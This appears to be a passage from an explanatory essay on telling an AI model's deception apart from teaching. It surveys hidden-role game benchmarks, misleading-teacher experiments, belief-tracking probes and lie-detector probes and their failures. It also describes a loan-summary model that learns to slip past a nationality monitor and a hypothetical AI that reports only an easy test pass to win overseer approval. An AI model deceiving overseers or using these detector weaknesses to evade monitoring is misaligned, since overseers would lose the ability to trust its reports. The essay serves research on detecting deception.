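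Of these tests, this one comes closest to testing whether a model can tell kind deception from selfish deception. A model that recognizes Jamey's lie but not his reason for it can't tell which kind it is. Current models are probably better at this, since the ones in the study date from 2024 and early 2025. Recognizing Jamey's motive would still not reveal the model's own motives.

### Deceiving when the rules call for it

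Thilo Hagendorff reported in 2024 that larger models such as GPT-4 could carry out simple deception strategies. In one of his scenarios, a burglar asks an agent where to find something valuable, and the model has to decide what the agent should do. The result shows that GPT-4 could work out which answer would send the burglar to the wrong place. Most people would mislead the burglar too, so the result is no reason to expect GPT-4 to mislead an overseer.

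More recent tests use games in which some players must hide their roles. In Among Us, most players are crewmates doing chores on a spaceship, and one or two are impostors who secretly kill them. In meetings, the players discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to throw out. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analyzed 1,100 of these games between language models. Impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. They equivocated more under social pressure, but it rarely helped them win.

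If deception rarely decides the game, then a model's win record is a poor measure of how well it deceives. An impostor can win by staying out of sight, by timing its kills well, or because the crewmates make mistakes. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a separate tournament for language models, had the same problem with the party game Mafia. A model can rank highly there because its opponents blunder, as well as because it plays well.

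#### Measuring what the other players believe

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) uses a benchmark called AmongUs-X, which comprises more than 8,700 games with 21 models. At fixed points in each meeting, players report how likely they think each other player is to be an impostor. Comparing their answers before and after a discussion shows whether an impostor changed anyone's mind.

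This is close to what a listener model is supposed to predict, and Mirakhor used it to check what ratings based on wins measure. In games between different models, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with how well it identified impostors (0.81), but its rating as an impostor hardly correlated with how well it deceived the others (0.22). Squaring these correlations shows that detection could account for about 66 percent of the variation in crewmate ratings, and deception for about 5 percent of the variation in impostor ratings. With only 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. Impostor ratings were more closely related to how well the impostors survived (0.47).

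The link may be weak partly because the models were all poor deceivers. When each played against copies of itself, all 21 scored below zero for deception, presumably because the impostors' talk drew more suspicion than it removed. Larger models were better at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving crewmates. If all the models deceive about equally badly, no rating can rank them by that skill.

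The method depends on players reporting their beliefs accurately. In games between different models, the crewmates' reports were well calibrated. When they gave a 30 percent chance that a player was an impostor, that was true about 30 percent of the time. Mirakhor also estimated the beliefs of open models from the probabilities they gave to possible answers. In games between copies of the same model, these estimates correlated only moderately with the stated beliefs (0.34), so it's unclear which of the two, if either, drives a player's vote. The game software also rejects statements that aren't grounded in what happened and makes the model try again, so it partly shapes what the impostors say.

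An overseer should therefore measure what listeners believe instead of whether the speaker succeeded. In the test-report example, an AI's approval rate doesn't show whether it deceives anyone, because an AI whose programs are all sound will also get approval. An overseer could record how likely a flaw seems before and after reading each report, then compare both estimates with what a thorough test finds.

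#### Labeling tactics by their goal

Someone who wants to train a detector needs examples of deception with labels, and so has to decide what makes a statement deceptive. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, did this for a simplified version of Avalon, another game with hidden traitors. Their table of 37 tactics has four rows for how a player handles information:

- sharing it openly
- shaping it by omission or emphasis
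- speaking without regard for accuracy
- stating something known to be false.

Its four columns describe the player's goal, from cooperating to sabotaging others.

Each row of the table contains both innocent and hostile tactics. Sharing information openly includes presenting evidence, but also "truthful misdirection". The row for false statements includes bold lies and honest mistakes, though honest mistakes fit its description badly because the speaker doesn't know the statement is false. The same words can therefore belong in different columns, depending on the speaker's goal. An inspector faces this problem when a program's report is true. The researchers could sort the tactics into columns only because they had assigned the players' roles and knew who was a traitor.

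The detectors trained on these games were based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On 25 new games, the best detector outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and did about as well as Claude Opus 5.5. But language models wrote nearly all the dialogue, following instructions to use particular tactics, so the detector may partly have learned how a model writes lines for a villain. Encouragingly, on 20 games played by people, every trained detector also beat Qwen3-8B without this training.

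That is evidence that training can help a model catch players who have been told to deceive, but it doesn't show how often a model would deceive without such instructions. Avalon and Among Us require some players to deceive the others, so a model that refused to do so in those roles would be playing badly. An impostor that gives itself away in every meeting is unskilled but not necessarily honest, and the same model might still slant a report to its overseer if an easy opportunity came up.

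### A teacher that can also mislead

The most direct comparison of teaching and deceiving comes from Swarnadeep Saha, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal's *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023). They had one language model teach a weaker one by explaining how to answer questions. The teacher could explain only some of the questions, so it had to choose those where an explanation would help most. For each question, it estimated how likely the student was to answer correctly with and without an explanation.

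Suppose, using invented numbers, that the student has a 90 percent chance of answering one question correctly without help and a 95 percent chance with it, while on another question help would raise its chance from 30 to 80 percent. The teacher should explain the second question, where the gain is 50 percentage points instead of 5. Choosing questions this way improved the student's results when the teacher could give only a few explanations. Tailoring the explanations to the particular student also helped.

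The researchers also tested misaligned teachers, whose intentionally misleading explanations lowered the student's performance to the level of random guessing. A deceiver could reverse the helpful teacher's method by estimating how much a false explanation would lower the student's chance of being right on each question, then choosing the questions with the largest drop.

However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage depended on modeling the student. A student that trusts its teacher will do badly if the teacher confidently explains wrong answers, even if the teacher knows nothing about the student. Researchers could test this by removing each teacher's model of the student, then measuring how much less the helpful teacher helps and the misleading teacher harms. If both effects shrank by a similar amount, that would be good evidence that helping and misleading draw on the same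 ability.

Comparing scores across many models would be weaker evidence. Suppose we gave 50 models a test of teaching and a test of deceiving, and the scores had a correlation of 0.81. It would be tempting to conclude that a single listener model is behind both. But if each score had a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, and the two had nothing else in common, they would still have a correlation of

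0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

with each other. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, just as older children do.

A negative correlation can be equally misleading. When the models in AmongUs-X played against copies of themselves, those that were best at finding impostors tended to be worst at surviving as impostors (a correlation of −0.62). But a model that is good at finding impostors also plays the crewmates its own impostors face, so those impostors would fare badly however well they deceived. The correlation is therefore not good evidence that detecting and deceiving are separate skills.

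Saha and colleagues' misaligned teachers misled their students because the researchers had set them up to do so. The persuaders in Moore and colleagues' game held back facts because the game required it, and the impostors hid their identity because they had been given that role. To learn about a model's own inclinations, researchers would have to let it gain from someone's false belief without telling it to create one. They could adapt the persuasion game by telling the model that it earns a bonus if the target chooses A, but asking it only to help the target decide. They could then count how often it mentions the facts that favor B, and compare this with games that offer it no bonus.

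## Finding the difference inside a model

A model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test ends. In principle, reading the model's aim from its internal activity would avoid this problem. Researchers have found some of the mechanisms that language models use to track people's beliefs. They have also built detectors that are good at spotting models that have been told to lie. It is much less clear whether those detectors could distinguish a model that is deceiving a listener from one that is teaching and thinks just as hard about the listener.

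### Probes and interventions

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a character in a story believes a statement. They run the model on many labeled examples, record the activations *x*, and look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make

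P(yes | *x*) = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*)

high for the examples labeled "yes" and low for the rest. The function σ converts any number into a probability.

A probe can show that a model contains some information without showing that the model uses it. You could estimate a car's speed from the noise of its tires, but muffling the noise wouldn't slow the car down. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change its activations while it runs, which is called a causal intervention, and see whether its answer changes as they predicted.

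Zhu, Zhang and Wang used both methods on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They followed the story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." They trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

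The probes read the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. They could predict whether the statement was true from many of the heads. They could not predict Noor's belief from most heads, but could do so with more than 80 percent accuracy from a group in the middle layers.

Zhu and colleagues intervened by pushing the activations in the direction that their probes associated with a false statement that the character believed. Mistral's score on false-belief questions rose from 33 to 66 percent. Pushes in random directions had almost no effect, so the model does seem to use whatever that direction represents. Its score on true-belief questions fell from 95 to 85 percent, partly because it gave more answers that the grading program couldn't recognize. The push may also have made the model too likely to treat characters as mistaken.

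### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps in more detail, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container, and neither sees what the other does. Suppose Bob fills his with beer and then Carla fills hers with coffee. Asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model appears to do the following:

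1. It tags each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the tags for Carla, her container and the drink together.
3. When the question arrives, it uses the tags for Carla and her container to find the matching record, and retrieves the tag "second drink".
4. It uses that tag to find the word "coffee", and answers.

The evidence comes from copying activations between stories. In one experiment, the other story mentioned the characters in reverse order and used different drinks, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink in that story. When Prakash and colleagues copied that story's activations from after layer 56 into the original run, the model answered "tea", which suggests that these layers hold the drink's name. When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to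 both stories, but it is the first drink in the original, so this is what we would expect if those layers hold only the tag "first drink".

When Bob can see what Carla does in the story, the model also stores a tag at the sentence that establishes this, and later uses the tag to add what Carla knows to its representation of what Bob knows. Copying the relevant activations from such a story into one where Bob can't see Carla changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink Bob would have seen.

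An AI in the test-report example could use a similar lookup to work out that its overseer has seen the easy result but not the thorough one. A tutor could use it to recall which fractions a pupil has already met. Prakash and colleagues hope that studying these mechanisms will help people recognize deception and persuasion from a model's internals. But the lookup only retrieves what someone believes, so it would return the same answer whether the speaker wants to correct the belief or exploit it.

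It is also only part of a listener model, since both studies asked only what characters in a story already believed.

### Detectors for deception

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intent to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Researchers tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. In both cases they fill in the model's reply with the same unfinished statement, such as "The blue whale is the...". They train a probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Because the reply breaks off before it becomes true or false, the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true.

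*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUROC scores of 0.96 to 0.999 for these probes on strategic deception that was not in their training data. AUROC is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

An overseer using such a probe also has to choose the threshold rating that sets off an alarm. The original researchers reported catching at least 96 percent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold from ratings of individual words or word pieces, not from the average over each response that the method called for. When they corrected this, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

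False alarms may matter more than that drop. Suppose one response in a thousand is deceptive (an invented rate). Among 100,000 responses, the corrected probe would catch 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 999 of the others, so only about 7 percent of its alarms would be genuine. Even if it caught 96 of the 100, only about 9 percent would be genuine.

#### Lies that nobody requested

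Cooney and colleagues also tested detectors on models that had learned in training to keep a secret. One of these models assumes the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but it denies having any idea of the user's gender if the user asks. This is better evidence of a lie than a false denial alone, because the model acts on the belief it denies having.

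The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it leaves alone. Guessing would score 0.5. The median results for three kinds of detector were:

| Detector | Lies in response to a prompt | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer, using the 2025 method | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
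| Classifier based on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The alarm threshold was part of the problem. The 2025 method still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it tended to rate lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold put most of them on the same side. Training doesn't fully explain the poor results either, because that method and the unrelated questions also did little better than chance when a prompt told an ordinary model to keep the gender secret.

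A language model that read the other model's written reasoning did much better, scoring 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that the comparison favored this model because they had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Other tests gave similar results. Cooney and colleagues report that the 2025 probes and the unrelated questions both had near-chance accuracy in many settings of Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector almost perfectly separated truthful answers from lies that a prompt had requested. At the threshold in use, it caught only 9 percent of a small model's spontaneous lies and 2 percent of a larger model's, though an overseer is mostly worried about these unrequested lies.

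Natarajan and colleagues suspected that deception is too varied for one probe to catch. Across ten sets of examples, the standard probe averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a set in which prompts told the model to lie, but 0.374 on one in which the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

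They then trained probes on instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as white lies, bluffs and concealment. The average rose to 0.797 when they chose the best of these probes for each set after seeing the results. An overseer couldn't do this in practice, but could pick a probe in advance if only one kind of deception were a serious concern. The exact wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained about 70 percent of the variation among 2,000 probes, far more than the layer or the facts did.

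### What the probes pick up instead

A probe that depends so heavily on its training examples may have learned something that merely accompanies lying. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists several things earlier probes had picked up: negation, how probable a text is, scenarios that involve deception, and writing style. *The Truth Was Never Gone* adds that if the model answers truthfully in every training example, the true answer is always the one the task calls for, so a probe could learn to recognize either.

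von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, pulled some of these things apart. In one of their tests, a model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe sees either "(13)", which is correct but ignores the formatting rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe that has confused honesty with obedience will prefer the wrong answer. Another test makes the false answer more likely than the true one, by showing the model earlier questions for which wrong answers earned points. In a third, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief.

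Eight existing probes each failed at least one of the three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts together with answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three. This suggests that better training examples can remove a confusion once someone has identified it.

A detector may well also mistake reasoning about a listener for deception, and the usual comparisons would not reveal the error. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds on answers to general requests and compared lies with honest answers to trivia questions. Von Klinski and colleagues compared a flat-earther's claims, among others, with an ordinary assistant's short factual answers. A convincing lie may take much more thought about what someone believes than an honest answer to a trivia question does. As in the brain-imaging studies, a detector could score well by responding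 to that thought rather than to the deception.

A probe with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent on general requests may therefore have a much higher rate on tutoring. If one response in 20 were tutoring and the probe flagged a fifth of those, tutoring alone would add one false alarm per 100 responses. The probe may also have a higher false-alarm rate on responses that persuade with evidence.

Tact has appeared mainly on the other side of the comparison. Natarajan and colleagues included white lies and partial truths among the kinds of deception their probes learned to detect. That suits a developer who forbids white lies, but a fair test of false alarms would also need tactful truths. (They did write seven pairs of instructions for behavior that wasn't deceptive, but used them to train probes rather than as a matched test.)

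Even a perfect lie detector would miss the deception in the test-report example, because the easy pass that the AI reports is a true result. Cooney and colleagues count as lies only false statements that the model believes to be false. An overseer could still use such a detector by asking whether the program had failed any test, since the AI would then have to admit the failure, refuse to answer or lie.

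*The Geometry of Lies* mentions the possibility that a model might deceive people by switching to a character who doesn't know the truth and so believes everything it says. An AI that skips a thorough test to avoid learning about a flaw does something similar. A probe for statements the model knows are false would miss both.

### Too few reliable labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle is a lack of examples that researchers can confidently label. To test a detector, researchers must already know which responses are strategically deceptive. That depends on what the model believes and wants, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal.

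Smith and colleagues adapted a scale that biologists use for deception in animals. Passive deception is something an animal can't turn off, such as a stick insect's resemblance to a twig. Conditioned deception is an innate or learned response to a cue, such as an opossum playing dead when threatened. In tactical deception, an animal or person acts because of the effect on someone else's mind, as a poker player does when bluffing. Smith and colleagues want detectors for tactical deception, because developers can usually find and train away simpler kinds by watching what a model does.

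Conditioned deception can be hard to tell from tactical deception. Suppose a dog whines at the door as though it needs to relieve itself, then plays in the garden once its owner lets it out. It may be trying to fool the owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly skeptical. If it keeps whining the same way, it is probably following a habit.

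In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a language model summarizes loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides on them. Training rewards decisions that favor certain nationalities, but a monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learns to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It may be planning to get around the monitor, or it may have learned a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues suspect a habit because the training task was so narrow.

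In the test-report example, researchers could tell the AI that the overseer has already seen the failed thorough test. An AI with a fixed habit of showing passes would still send the easy pass, but one that tracks the overseer's beliefs would recognize that the easy pass can no longer win approval.

A good tutor would also respond to a change in the listener's beliefs, for example by choosing a different example after learning that the pupil already understands halves. The skeptical-owner test therefore shows whether a speaker is using a model of the listener, but not whether the speaker is using it to deceive. To determine that, we still need to know whether the speaker would promote a belief it knew to be false.

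#### Role-play and altered beliefs

Many supposed examples of deception come from prompts that tell a model to play a role. In one, the President asks the model, playing a secret service agent, about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its steady voice and racing pulse, as if writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, so it may not have been trying to fool anyone.

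A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Asking Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If Gemini made a false statement about its identity after being told it was Qwen, that would therefore be closer to an honest mistake than a lie.

Researchers disagree about whether networks have beliefs at all. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps predict its behavior, while others think a belief requires an internal structure that represents its content. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn against using such mental terms without good evidence, and compare some research on scheming AI to the failed attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language.

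Researchers can avoid some of these doubts by using only cases in which the model writes down its plan to deceive. But a probe tested on these cases may detect only the written plan and miss a model that deceives without writing its plan down.

### Splitting deception into parts

Another proposal is to split strategic deception into the abilities it needs and look for each one separately. Its proponents suggest that a strategic deceiver needs:

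- a model of the world
- a model of itself, including whether it is in training or in use
- a model of the user
- a way to pursue a goal over a long time
- some means of reasoning where its overseer can't see it.

Researchers can study at least some of these abilities in existing models, as the work on belief tracking shows. But most of them are also useful for cooperation. A tutor who plans a term of lessons has to know the subject and the limits of their own knowledge, track what the pupil understands, and work toward a distant goal. Hidden reasoning is more suspicious, but a tutor also withholds the answer while deciding on a hint. Even finding all five abilities in one model would not show that it was deceptive.

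The list could be more useful for ruling out deception, since a model that lacked one of these abilities would presumably be a poor long-term schemer. But it could still hide its goal, like Alice in the grid game.

The model may also have no single part that contains its aim. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. The program need not represent discovered attacks anywhere, because each one can emerge from a general search through possible moves. If a model's deception emerged in a similar way, the hoped-for split into a world model and an objective would not reveal a deceptive aim to an inspector.

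### Making self and other more alike

Instead of looking for deception, researchers could try to change how a model represents other people. This is the idea behind a training method called self-other overlap. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes the method as it applies to language models. The researchers write pairs of prompts, one about the model itself and one about someone else, and record the activations that each produces. Further training then reduces

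*D*(*A*_self, *A*_other),

a measure of how different the two sets of activations are. The hope is that a model that represents others much as it represents itself will be less inclined to mislead them.

The researchers trained three models this way, five times each, and tested each version on 250 variations of a scenario in which it could deceive someone. They also checked the models' general performance on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation.

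A model could deceive less often after this training because it has become less willing to deceive, or because it has become worse at distinguishing what it knows from what someone else knows. The second change would also make it a worse teacher. If an AI that knows the answer is 5/6 assumes that its pupil knows it too, it has no reason to explain anything. Such a model would also fail the false-belief test, because it would expect Sally to look in the box.

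Zhu and colleagues improved Mistral's performance on false-belief questions by pushing its activations in a direction that separated a character's belief from the truth. This gives some grounds for concern about training that brings self and other closer together. Such training could push activations in the opposite direction, although it might affect quite different ones.

A conversation benchmark can't settle this, because a model can do well on most of it without tracking how someone else's beliefs differ from its own. False-belief stories would be a better check, and a teaching task would be better still. If the trained model could still find the example that corrects a pupil's mistake, but no longer chose the report that misleads an overseer, that would suggest the training had changed its aim and left its model of the listener intact.

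### A proposed matched experiment

Researchers could look for a system's aim separately from its model of the listener by comparing two systems that talk to the same listener about the same facts, one aiming to inform and the other to mislead when that benefits it. The test-report example would be a convenient place to try this proposal.

Researchers would train several copies of one language model on the informing score from that example, and several other copies on the approval score plus a small bonus for making the overseer more confident that the program was sound. All copies would see the same programs, test results and prompts. The prompts would not mention honesty or deception, so a probe could not succeed by detecting an instruction to be honest or to deceive. The overseer would be a simple piece of software that accepted every report as true.

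Before looking inside the copies, the researchers would need to check that training had worked. Each copy should adapt to overseers with new beliefs, which would be evidence that it wasn't following a fixed habit. The two groups should also choose opposite reports when a program was flawed but passed the easy test.

The researchers would then train a probe on only the sound programs to distinguish the two groups. For these programs, both groups would show the thorough pass and expect the overseer to become certain the program was sound. Since the facts, the message and the predicted belief would be the same, the probe would have to use some other difference between the groups.

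The difference the probe detects might still be trivial, such as the approval-seeking copies' lack of practice at reporting failures. The researchers should therefore test the probe on copies it was not trained on, and then on copies trained on a different task. In Shafto and colleagues' rectangle game, for example, one group could learn to mark points that teach the correct rectangle and another to mark points that suggest a wrong one.

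Causal interventions would provide a stricter test. If the listener model and the aim are separate, changing each one should have a different effect:

| What the researchers change inside the copy | Informing copy | Approval-seeking copy |
|---|---|---|
| Which test it thinks the overseer considers thorough, when the program is sound | Shows the pass from that test | Shows the pass from that test |
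| The activity that seems to represent its aim, when the program is flawed but passes the easy test | Switches to the easy pass | Switches to the failed thorough test |

In the second row, the copy's predictions of what the overseer would believe after each report should stay the same. If they changed too, the researchers would have altered the listener model along with the aim, or instead of it. If no intervention could switch the report without changing the predictions, the aim might be spread across many habits, or the researchers might have looked in the wrong place.

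Researchers would still need to measure how often a probe that passed these tests raises false alarms on honest speakers who think hard about their listeners. They could try it on tutors who correct a pupil's mistake, colleagues who phrase an unwelcome truth kindly, and debaters who choose accurate evidence to change someone's mind. To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate for one of these groups was below 1 percent, they would need about 299 independent cases from that group with no alarms, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.
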